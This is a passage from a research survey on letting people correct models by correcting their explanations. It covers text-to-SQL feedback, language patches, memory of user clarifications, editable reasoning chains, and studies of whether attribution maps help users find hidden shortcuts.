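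The gain on later questions also came mostly from the solved queries. When the memory held only earlier questions and their correct queries, the same parser reached 49.4%. Adding the lessons it had drawn from the expert's comments, and storing them in more detail, raised accuracy by about two points. In a simpler version of the parser, adding the lessons lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 43.7%. The comments were still useful indirectly, because they had helped produce the solved queries.

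Cook and colleagues tested expert feedback on SQL, not ordinary users' corrections to an explanation, and their simulated expert could see the correct query. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) reports that simulated users in such tests sometimes leak parts of the correct query or drift from the original task. Its own simulator limits this risk by sorting each clarification request into one of three permitted types before replying. Cook and colleagues instructed the parser not to ask for the correct query, but the simulated expert's job was to prescribe corrections, so the 91% may be higher than a real expert would achieve.

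### When the first answer is usually right

Better parsers leave fewer mistakes to correct, and the remaining ones are harder. Elgohary and colleagues tested NL-EDIT on the mistakes of three newer parsers without retraining it:

| Parser | Accuracy alone | Mistakes repaired | Accuracy with NL-EDIT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Struct | 41.3% | 41.1% | 61.6% | 20.3 |
| EditSQL | 57.6% | 28.0% | 66.6% | 8.9 |
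| TaBERT | 65.2% | 22.7% | 71.1% | 5.9 |
| RAT-SQL | 69.7% | 21.3% | 74.0% | 4.3 |

The percentage of mistakes repaired counts only queries that the templates could explain. If NL-EDIT had repaired as large a share of RAT-SQL's mistakes as of Seq2Struct's, the gain would have been about 8 points instead of 4. So the gain shrank both because RAT-SQL made fewer mistakes and because NL-EDIT repaired a smaller share of them. The number of edits needed per query hardly changed, but the queries were more complex and their explanations longer. Elgohary and colleagues suspect that this made the mistakes harder to locate.

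These figures also assume that users never "correct" a query that is already right. Suppose a parser gets a share a of its queries right, users repair a share f of the wrong ones, and they spoil a share b of the right ones. The accuracy after correction is then

a + (1 − a)f − ab

For a parser that is right 90% of the time, correction improves accuracy only if the share of wrong queries that users fix (f) is more than nine times the share of correct queries that they break (b). The annotators of SPLASH rejected 3.6% of the correct queries they saw. If every such rejection made a correct query wrong, users would have to fix more than 32% of the wrong queries to keep accuracy from falling. A system can reduce this risk by letting users undo their edits, as SQLucid does.

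The experiments with editable steps do not show how much people would improve a very accurate parser, because the real users worked with one whose first query was right about half the time. With a simulated user, STEPS reached about 98% accuracy whether the parser started at 57.6% or 74.5%. *QueryGenie* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, with a display that lets users follow the model's reasoning and intervene at critical points.

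A parser that is accurate on one benchmark may still need frequent correction elsewhere. According to *SQLucid*, a system built on GPT-4 had reached about 90% on Spider by 2024. GPT-4o reached only 33% on BIRD without the expert notes, though that version dates from May 2024 and newer models may do better. But a model cannot determine from the question alone which of two plausible tables a company treats as authoritative, or what a user meant by an ambiguous phrase. Corrections are most likely to remain useful for mistakes like these, where the user or a colleague has information that the parser lacks.

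## Can people correct a language model by correcting its stated reasons?

When a language model explains an answer in ordinary words, the explanation is more text from the same model, and the answer may or may not depend on it. Correcting the explanation therefore may not change the answer, whereas changing a clause in a database query changes what the database does, because the database runs every clause. Researchers have still built many systems that let people correct a model's explanations. Some apply the correction only to the current answer. Others use it to update the model's weights or save it in a memory that the system consults later, so it may also help with other questions.

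### Training on corrected words

*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source tool that retrains a text classifier when users correct the importance of single words. The tool highlights the words that most influenced a prediction, and the user clicks a word to lower or raise its importance. If the model relies on "muslims" to label a post as hate speech, the user can reject that word for that post or for every post that contains it. The target importance is 0 for a rejected word and 1 for a word whose importance the user raised. Retraining adds a penalty for the distance between the model's importance scores and these targets. The scores come from the model's gradients, so the user corrects an attribution map, not reasons that the model has written.

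Lee and colleagues simulated the corrections with words that people had already marked in SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. They then tested the classifier on SST and on three collections of reviews that it had not trained on:

| Accuracy | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 93.4% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| Penalty on squared distance | 94.7% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 94.5% |
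| Penalty on absolute distance | 94.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 94.0% |

The corrections helped most on the unfamiliar reviews, though one result was slightly worse. Results for hate speech were less consistent. When the simulated user rejected the names of social groups in posts that the model had classified correctly, accuracy rose from 88.2% to 90.1% on one outside dataset. On another, it fell from 64.5% to 62.3% or 59.3%, depending on the penalty. The only human participants were two graduate students, whom Lee and colleagues timed as they marked words.

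### Patches in ordinary language

Rejecting a word is too blunt a correction when the word's meaning depends on context. "Bomb" is praise in "The tacos were the bomb" but not in a report that the police found one in a restaurant. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) let developers write rules for these cases, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". Training only teaches the model how to apply such rules. The rules themselves stay in a list, which developers can edit without retraining the model.

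One part of the network, the gate, estimates the probability g that the rule's condition holds for an input. Another part, the interpreter, predicts the label from the input together with the rule's consequence, here "food is good". The final prediction is a weighted average:

g × I + (1 − g) × f

I is the interpreter's prediction and f is the original model's. Suppose the original model gives the sentence about tacos a 30% chance of being positive, the interpreter gives it 95%, and the gate is 0.9. The patched prediction is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 89%. For the police report, the gate should be close to zero, which leaves the original prediction almost unchanged.

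During training, Murty and colleagues used invented words such as "wug" to replace adjectives that gave away the label. The meaning of these words changed from one example to the next, so the model had to use the rule to get the label right.

The researchers wrote the rules, or patches, themselves after looking at 10 to 20 of the model's errors on a dataset. Two rules about star ratings raised accuracy on Yelp reviews that mention stars from 93.1% to 94.5%. Rules for several slang words, one per word, raised accuracy on reviews containing those words from 89.1% to 93.2%, and the model still got every control sentence that used the words literally right. Putting the rules into the input without the special training reduced accuracy on those control sentences to 70.1%. Later language models can follow such rules from a prompt alone, as in the comment filters that non-programmers wrote for YouTube.

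Seven rules about family relationships raised the F1 score for recognising married couples in text from 65.5 to 72.9. Six of the seven lowered the score when used alone, because the gate often used a rule where it did not apply. With all seven available, the gate could usually pick a better match. Even then, the chosen rule actually applied in only 72% of the cases where the rules turned a wrong prediction into a right one, and in the rest the model reached the right answer through a rule that did not apply.

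Ordinary fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches on the star ratings or the married couples. It needed only 16 for the slang, but it made the model worse at handling literal uses. Murty and colleagues worked from wrong predictions without seeing the model's reasons for them, so their patches corrected the model by supplying reasons rather than by correcting its own.

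### Remembering what the user meant

In *MemPrompt*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) let users correct GPT-3's stated understanding of a question. They had GPT-3, which was too expensive to retrain, write down how it understood each question along with its answer. Asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 might answer "wood" and state that this is a homophone. The user can reply that "similar to" means "with similar meaning". The program stores this clarification with the question and adds it to the prompt when someone asks a similar question. Users don't need to know the right answer to give such feedback, only what they meant.

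A simulated user supplied all the feedback in the main tests. The table compares MemPrompt with GPT-3 alone and with a simpler method that puts as much recent feedback as possible into every prompt:

| Task | GPT-3 alone | Recent feedback in every prompt | MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, antonyms and similar | 37% | 80% | 98% |
| Unscrambling words | 77% | 91% | 90% |
| Moral judgements, feedback names a category | 48.3% | not tested | 60.0% |
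| Moral judgements, feedback in free text | 34.4% | not tested | 45.2% |

The 98% score has two limitations. There were only five kinds of word question, so one clarification could apply to many later questions, and the score measures how often GPT-3 described the task correctly, not how often it answered correctly. For the word tasks, a correct description almost always came with a correct answer. In the moral judgements with categories, the accuracy of GPT-3's description was only loosely related to that of its verdict, with a correlation of 0.36, so a user who corrected the description could be much less confident of correcting the verdict.

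### Teaching TeachMe about magnets

In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022), Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark use a memory for facts about the world. They want users to teach a system by correcting its explanations, and they mention explanatory interactive learning as another name for this. Their system, TeachMe, answers science questions with a short argument that the user can dispute. For the question "Can a magnet attract a penny?", it works as follows:

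1. TeachMe turns the possible answers into statements, here "A magnet can attract a penny" and "A magnet cannot attract a penny".
2. For each statement, a language model writes premises from which the statement would follow.
3. TeachMe puts each premise back to the model as a yes-or-no question and discards the argument if the model answers no.
4. It scores the remaining arguments, and the statement with the best argument becomes the answer.
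5. The user accepts the argument or corrects it, for example by marking a premise as false or adding a missing fact. TeachMe saves the correction and tries again.

TeachMe first answers that a magnet can attract a penny, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user objects that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe then gives the same answer with a new explanation, that a penny is made of copper and a magnet can attract copper. The answer changes only after the user marks the claim about magnets and copper as false too. After the first correction, the model replaced one bad reason with another, much as the bird classifier used a chain once it was forbidden to use a patch of branches.

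The memory now contains two new sentences, "A penny is made of copper" and "A magnet cannot attract copper". When the user asks about a copper pan, TeachMe retrieves up to five sentences from the memory that share words with the question and adds them to the model's input. It also makes the model write a separate argument beginning with each sentence, so that the model has to try every retrieved fact. This time TeachMe answers correctly at the first attempt, although the model's weights have not changed.

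### How far the lessons carried over

In the larger tests, a simulated user supplied the key fact for every training question that TeachMe got wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz, a similar set. But the same model scored 75.2% and 74.1% when it answered directly, without writing an argument, so the corrections gained 1.8 points on each set over that simpler method. The stored corrections could help only if the new questions overlapped with the old ones, so Dalvi Mishra and colleagues re-split QuaRTz so that questions in both parts would rely on the same key facts.

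The average doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. On OBQA, 74 of the 500 test answers went from wrong to right. Since the number of correct answers rose by only 22, about 52 must have gone from right to wrong. In a sample of 50 improved answers, about a quarter relied on an irrelevant fact and an incoherent argument that happened to support the right choice. In a sample of 50 failures, the search missed the needed fact in 27 cases even though it was in the memory.

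Eight colleagues of the researchers then taught TeachMe in person. Each worked through the same five questions, all of which TeachMe had got wrong. On average, they made 2.7 corrections per question and took 19 minutes for all five. Afterwards TeachMe answered 97% of those questions correctly. On 26 new questions about the same five facts, its accuracy rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight people, 41 answers to new questions went from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. In one of the seven, TeachMe had correctly chosen salmon as the animal that uses gills, but it switched to penguins after retrieving the true but irrelevant fact that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns.

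Corrections from real users improved TeachMe's performance on new questions, which few experiments in this field can show. But the test was small, and Dalvi Mishra and colleagues had picked its questions because TeachMe struggled with them.

### Finding the wrong step

TeachMe's arguments are two or three lines long. Newer reasoning models write out their intermediate steps before they answer, and this chain of thought can have more than a hundred steps. A user has to find the mistake in it before correcting it.

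Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool that checks a model's chain of reasoning. It checks factual claims against web sources, uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from earlier ones, and draws the chain as a diagram with suspect steps in red. On 13 chains that annotators had checked sentence by sentence, it found an average of 80% of the errors. Only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong, so users must check every warning. Sixteen people tried the tool on two chains and gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, a rating that reflects their opinion of the tool rather than the number of errors found. Users could not edit the steps, though several asked to.

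*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has the model write self-contained steps that a user can check one at a time. Participants rated this format more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning, and the model's solutions to mathematical problems were no worse.

Many users cannot see the model's original reasoning steps. According to Chen and colleagues, in March 2026 the apps of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only summaries of the reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text. A user who corrects a summary is correcting text that the model did not use to produce its answer.

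### Editing the steps

Hippo, the prototype in *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), lets users edit a model's reasoning before they see its answer. It arranges the chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, as a tree of topics. Where the reasoning depends on something only the user knows, such as the budget for a trip, the display pauses and shows the user a question. Users can also add, rewrite or delete any part of the tree. DeepSeek-R1 then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

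Sixteen people used Hippo and a plain version in which they could edit the reasoning as running text. They asked for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who helps himself to their food. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the plain version. Their satisfaction with the answers did not differ significantly (6.06 and 5.50). Even with Hippo, they rarely changed anything unless the system asked them a question. In the plain version, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so Pang and colleagues could not measure whether the edits made the advice more accurate.

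Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025), in *Vis-CoT*, did measure accuracy. Their interface draws the steps as a graph, and the user can cut off a wrong step with everything that follows from it, or add a new step from which the model continues. They recruited 24 people and randomly assigned them to this interface or to a control condition:

| Accuracy | Reasoning visible but not editable | Editable reasoning |
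|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions needing several facts | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| Planning tasks | 68.0% | 92.0% |

The differences are large, but the paper gives no margins of error. The model was Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model that makes mistakes current models rarely make. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a farm's animals have 98 legs, then added two for the farmer. The user deleted the last two steps, which left the right answer. Anyone who can spot this mistake can also solve the problem. The study therefore shows that people and the model together did better than the model alone, but not that they did better than the people would have done alone.

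### Editing compared with telling

Most users correct a chatbot by telling it what it got wrong. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deep Interaction* that the model often acknowledges the mistake and then repeats it. Editing the model's written reasoning does not always prevent this. If a user corrects the second of three steps, the model may still reproduce its old third step and answer, because most of its input is unchanged.

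Zhou and colleagues' program therefore makes changes beyond the user's edit. It puts the edited passage in bold, hides the numbers in the passages before it, and removes most of what came after it. A second language model then condenses the result into a new prompt. They report that, on science and mathematics questions, this raised the rate of successful corrections by over 25% compared with dialogue and used about 40% less text.

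In *Co-FactChecker* (2026), Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues combine the two methods to check public claims. An expert comments in ordinary language, and an editing program turns each comment into a deletion, a rewritten step or general guidance. The model then continues from the edited reasoning, with its earlier verdict removed. In a dialogue, the faulty reasoning stays in the model's input and can keep influencing it.

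Sahnan and colleagues found that this method did better than dialogue in automatic tests and that human evaluators preferred it. The expert in the automatic tests was a language model that could consult the published fact-check, so its comments were probably better informed than those of someone checking a new claim.

Like most of the tools for correcting database queries, these systems apply the edits only to the question at hand.

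### Does the answer depend on the written reasons?

Editing a reason can correct an answer only if the answer depends on that reason. TeachMe meets this condition in part by design, because the scores of its arguments determine its answer. A reasoning model writes its steps before its answer, but no such rule ties the answer to those steps, and the network may have computed it in some other way.

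Text inserted into a model's reasoning can strongly affect its answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test using questions that three models almost always answered with a particular element included. The researchers inserted hints into the models' reasoning to see whether that element would disappear. In two Qwen models, the share of answers including it fell from over 99% to less than 15%. DeepSeek-R1 changed less, still including it in about 26% of answers after extreme hints and 44% after plausible ones.

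Changing an existing step usually has much less effect than inserting a hint. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), researchers deleted or altered one step at a time and left the rest of the chain in place. In the vast majority of cases this had no meaningful effect, which they attribute to repetition in the chain that let the model recover the answer from other steps. The two results are compatible because an inserted hint gives the model new information, while a deleted step often removes something that the chain contains elsewhere. A user who deletes a wrong assumption may therefore need to find every place where the model repeats it.

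*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) proposes a way to tell which reasoning steps affect a model's answer, and calls a step "decorative" if changing it has little effect. The researchers slightly alter the numbers in a step and compare the model's answers before and after. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. The second comparison can reveal the influence of a step that repeats earlier ones.

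Editing a model's reasoning can change its answer even if the model doesn't follow the edit. Suppose a step states that 12 boxes at $3 each cost $36, and a user changes the number of boxes to 15. If the answer depends on this step in the way the text suggests, it should become $45. An answer of $41 would show only that the edit had disturbed the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies a stricter standard by giving each change a known target answer and counting how often the model switches to it. Studies of editing interfaces usually count correct final answers instead, which is a weaker test, particularly if the user has typed the correct result into the reasoning.

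Models might also treat edited reasoning differently if they recognised it as edited. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that recent reasoning models had only a slight ability to detect changes and had trouble identifying what had changed. They were about as good at detecting changes to other models' reasoning as to their own.

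*VERS* (2026) avoids relying on the model's own account. One component translates the model's internal state at a given point into a written explanation. The researchers edit the explanation, and another component turns the old and new versions into vectors. They add a small multiple of the difference to the internal state and let the model continue. The table shows how often the next paragraph then began by expressing doubt, at points where the model had originally carried on and at points where it had stopped itself with "Wait":

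| Change to the internal state | Originally carried on | Originally wrote "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Explanation edited to express doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Explanation edited to continue | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The edits moved the model in the intended direction, and random changes of the same size had little effect. But the model still expressed doubt in about three-quarters of cases after the edit that should have made it continue. The test measured only how the next paragraph opened, not whether the final answer improved.

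An edit of this kind affects only one answer. Making it permanent would require training, and training against written reasoning can change the text without changing the behaviour.

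## Do explanations show users a shortcut they did not know about?

Users can correct a shortcut only if they notice it. An explanation can help them confirm a shortcut they already suspect, or it can reveal one nobody had thought of. Experiments often don't distinguish between these tasks, but finding an unsuspected shortcut is harder, and people need to do it when a model is accurate on every available test and has no known faults.

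In most tests of explanatory interactive learning, the researchers plant the shortcut and a program marks it, so users neither find nor mark it themselves. When people do take part, they usually get a hint. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a study whose instructions explained what shortcuts are and asked participants to remove concepts that reflected them. For one of the two models, the researchers had added some likely shortcuts to the list of concepts. Such a study can show that people recognise shortcuts when told to look for them, but not that they would look without being told.

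### Saint Bernards and waterfalls

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested attribution maps and the people reading them separately. To test the maps, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images in which they had pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network also classified 97% of sky and bamboo images correctly when they contained no animal, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

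They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with a mask that puts all the importance on the background. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. With a looser target, based on each method's own map of the empty background, all 15 scored at least 0.78. Overall, the maps did show the shortcut.

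The people were less reliable. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 volunteers from a university mailing list, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The volunteers saw photographs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether each model was ready to sell. One model was sound, while another had learned to associate each breed with a background, such as Saint Bernards with a waterfall and beagles with a canyon. Others had cruder faults, such as having been trained on random labels.

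The sound model's median rating was 4 or 3, depending on the type of map, and the background model's was 2 or 3. Most participants said that the background model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended selling it. They rejected the models with cruder faults much more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Users cannot detect a shortcut from wrong predictions while the shortcut still leads to correct ones.

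Adebayo and colleagues note that people may have relied on the labels because they could recognise the breeds themselves, which would be harder in an unfamiliar subject. The study also had no group that saw predictions without maps, so it can't show how much the maps contributed to the lower ratings.

### A hospital tag nobody mentioned

A later study by the same group, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added that comparison and varied whether people knew what to look for. It used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The researchers planted a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

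To check that a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the shortcut's class, they counted the model as faulty. If fewer than 10% switched, for every class and all three shortcuts, they counted it as normal. They then compared attribution maps in three ways. These are the similarity scores for input gradients on the hand X-rays:

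| Maps compared | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map and a mask of the shortcut, images with the shortcut | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Faulty and normal models' maps, images without the shortcut | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Faulty and normal models' maps, images with the shortcut | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The top row represents a user who knows where to look. The map picks out the tag fairly well but not the blur, which has no outline to highlight.

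The middle row represents a user who doesn't know about the shortcut and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person. The scores alone only weakly support this conclusion, because a similarity of 0.37 means the two models' maps differ. But users seldom have a normal model to compare against, and a map of a hand without a tag cannot highlight the tag.

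The bottom row concerns false alarms. The normal model's maps also tended to highlight the tag, although its predictions did not depend on it, so a highlighted tag does not prove that a model uses it. A more direct test is to add the tag to other images and see whether the predictions change, but someone must already suspect the tag to try this.

Two other kinds of explanation had the same limitation. For the first, TCAV, the user collects images that show a concept. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal representation that separates these images from others, then measures how the score for a class changes along that direction. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected the first two but missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results gave no sign of a fault. The second method, which ranks training images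 by their influence on a prediction, revealed the tag only if the user started from an image with a tag.

In the study with people, 200 participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
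|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only users who were both warned and shown TCAV explanations rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. TCAV names and scores each concept, so a warned user can see directly whether the model relies on the shortcut. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some unease. But showing influential images lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so their effect was not specific to the fault.

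*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to evaluate explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective after all. Its scores measure how well explanation methods detect shortcuts, not how well people do when they use the explanations. The 2020 experiment showed that the two can differ widely.

### What a single explanation can miss

An attribution map covers only the input being explained. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the example of a network that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training photographs. When the network mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow, Grad-CAM could not show why, because the patch was not in the image. The researchers then found the training images that had most influenced the prediction and mapped which pixels in them mattered. The top images showed sheep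 with the patch, and the maps highlighted the patch. This is more encouraging than the 2022 result because the researchers started from an image that did not contain the shortcut. However, the network had misclassified that image, which gave them a reason to investigate.

A map can also highlight the right place when the model uses the wrong property of it, as with the coloured digits. *Mask of Truth* describes this risk in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. Comparing accuracy on differently masked images did not reveal a shortcut there either.

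Richer explanations have not reliably helped users find shortcuts they did not know about. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) reports that people could not identify the relevant attributes from automatically discovered concepts. Images altered to show what would change a prediction were not significantly better than a simple baseline. Methods for examining a network's internal features have since improved, but *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting shortcuts a significant challenge. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, have shown promise when the shortcut is simple but often fail on data unlike the training data.

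Experts can do better when they have reason to suspect a shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), explanations showed that published systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on features unrelated to the disease. The researchers also recognised that the way the training data was assembled was almost ideal for producing shortcuts. Knowing how a dataset was assembled can help an expert decide what to look for, and an ordinary user may not have that knowledge.

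Two studies from 2026 tested whether people notice unfair models. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, 70 participants used a fairness tool to look for the group that a model disadvantaged most, and 42 identified it correctly. Their understanding of the tool did not predict whether they succeeded, but the time they spent on the task did. The tool was made for finding unfairness, so participants knew to look for it, yet 40% still chose the wrong group. Those who chose correctly did not necessarily know why the model treated that group worse.

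Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *“Trust Junk” Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, gave no such direction. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The 83 participants each saw eight predictions with one of three amounts of accurate but unhelpful information. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed problems involving race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups. Across all groups, three people partly identified what the model used, and nobody identified it fully.

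The extra detail in the displays included the candidate's scores on features the model ignored, such as grades, and these gave people plausible but false ideas of how the model worked. The displays were deliberately designed without any measure of each feature's importance, which would have exposed the model's fault at once. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant detail can hide a fault, but it does not show that accurate attribution would fail to reveal it.

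### When the model chooses what the user sees

In most versions of the loop, the procedure also selects which predictions the user inspects. If it selects inputs the model is unsure about, it skips those where the model is confidently wrong, so the user never sees these mistakes or their explanations. Even if every explanation the user sees is accurate, together they make the model look better than it is. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso identified this problem in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020) and called it narrative bias.

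The demonstration used 941 blue points and 100 red points on a plane. The red points formed 25 small clusters, and the classifier initially recognized only a few of them. It selected 140 points to query based on uncertainty, mostly around the red clusters it already recognized. After these queries, it still misclassified the other clusters with high confidence, so a user following the queries would have had no sign that those clusters existed.

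Their remedy is to let the user choose the examples, with a global explanation as a guide. A global explanation summarises the model's behaviour on all inputs. The method, explanatory guided learning, repeats four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Fit a small decision tree that imitates it, and turn the tree into rules, usually between 5 and 30.
3. Show the user each rule with the examples it covers.
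4. Ask the user for an example that a rule gets wrong, and add it to the training data with the correct label.

One rule derived from hepatitis records predicted that patients aged between 38.5 and 48.5 would die if their level of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme, was above 73. A doctor could judge such a rule quickly and look for a patient whose case contradicts it.

The tests used a simulated user who knew the correct labels and usually chose the worst rule. The probability of choosing rule i was

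exp(θmᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θmⱼ)

where mᵢ is 1 minus the rule's F1 score and θ represents attentiveness. With θ at 100, the simulated user chose a worst rule about 90% of the time. Popordanoska and colleagues measured narrative bias as the F1 score on the examples the user had seen minus the F1 score on test data, so a positive value means that the examples oversell the model. The averages for the red and blue points were:

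| How the method chooses examples | F1 on test data | Narrative bias |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks uncertain examples | 0.52 | +0.34 |
| Model picks uncertain but typical examples | 0.55 | +0.30 |
| User picks, balancing the classes, without explanations | 0.47 | +0.06 |
| User picks with the help of global explanations | 0.70 | −0.69 |

The gain in F1 is more informative than the negative bias, which follows almost automatically from the design. The simulated user looked for mistakes, so the model scored close to zero on the examples that user supplied. Someone who judged the model by those examples alone would badly underrate it. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that the bias measure means something different for their method, because its users also see the whole set of rules.

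The advantage was smaller on real data. The experiments covered 15 datasets, each in its original form and in a version with planted clusters of costly mistakes. Global explanations gave the best or tied-best F1 score on 15 of these 30 versions. On the altered banknote dataset, they reached 0.77, while active learning reached 0.85. Making the simulated user less attentive did little harm on two of the three datasets tested and improved the result on the third. On that third dataset, choosing examples at random also worked better than the method.

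The summary can also introduce error. If the rules can disagree with the classifier they summarise on up to a share ρ of inputs, a user who removes every visible mistake can still end up with a classifier that is wrong on up to 2ρ of inputs, or 10% when ρ is 5%. More detailed rules reduce this error but take more effort to read. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest using ordinary queries most of the time and showing the global explanation periodically or on request.

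Their method searches for confident mistakes, but a shortcut that holds throughout the available data causes no mistakes there. A rule could still include the shortcut, as in "if the corner patch is white, the digit is 0", and a user could object to it without finding a misclassified example. This requires features with meaningful names. The real datasets were tables with 4 to 30 features, and rules about individual pixels would be much harder to judge.

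### Grouping hundreds of explanations

For images, a program can group the attribution maps instead of writing rules. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced this approach, called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The program computes a map for every image in a class, usually with a method that passes the output score back through the network's layers until each pixel has a share of it. It then shrinks the maps to a coarser grid, measures how similar each pair is, and clusters the maps. Each cluster should correspond to a different way of reaching the prediction. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method to larger collections by plotting the maps as points on a plane, so a person can look for unusual groups.

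*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example with handwritten digits in which half of the 0s are red and all the other digits are white. The maps for the 0s form two clusters, one in which the network relies on colour and one in which it relies on shape. A user can discover the shortcut by comparing a few images from each cluster, without knowing about it beforehand or examining every map. The program doesn't determine which cluster is faulty, so the user still needs to know that colour is irrelevant.

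The example works because half of the 0s lack the shortcut. If every 0 were red, there might be only one cluster and nothing to compare. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found this kind of weakness in SpRAy, which did not reliably identify irrelevant features, especially when they appeared together with the features that define the class. The paper's own method changes features in generated images and observes how the model responds. It revealed large differences in what models relied on, even when their accuracy was similar.

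Other recent programs search for shortcuts with less human help. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers for suspicious cues, such as a word that the model associates with positive reviews. It takes training examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and checks whether the model predicts the associated label more often on these than when the cue is absent. It then uses altered texts to test the cues that pass this screening. The screening needs examples that contradict the cue, and Decoy MNIST's training images include none.

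*“World Knowledge” in the Weights* (2026) describes a search for shortcuts that requires no human annotation. It maps the relations between concepts inside an image classifier and looks for concepts the model relies on but that rarely occur with the class in an unbiased setting. The search found possible shortcuts for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a widely used type of model. It could save users from guessing what to test, although somebody must still decide what counts as an unbiased setting.

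### One correction can expose another shortcut

A model may use several shortcuts, and the strongest can hide the rest. In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), Pahde and colleagues therefore search for shortcuts again after each correction. The user looks for a shortcut with SpRAy or with pictures of the concepts the network has learned, then labels some of the affected images. From these labels, the program finds a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut, much as TCAV does for a concept, and uses it to locate the shortcut in each image. It then corrects the model, for example with an explanation penalty, and measures how much the model still relies on the shortcut. The cycle repeats until the search finds no more shortcuts, although some may remain.

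*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reduces the work of labelling. Once a user notices a shortcut in a handful of medical images, the method uses those images to score the rest for signs of it. This helps to find cases that the initial search missed, without the user having to search the whole collection by hand.

Friedrich and colleagues found a second shortcut through an explanation by accident. They had penalised a network for relying on the coloured patches in skin-lesion photographs. When they examined the corrected network with Grad-CAM, the map highlighted the dark corners of a photograph, which they had not suspected. They would not have noticed this from test accuracy, which had barely changed. The network may have started using the corners because the penalty made the patches harder to use.

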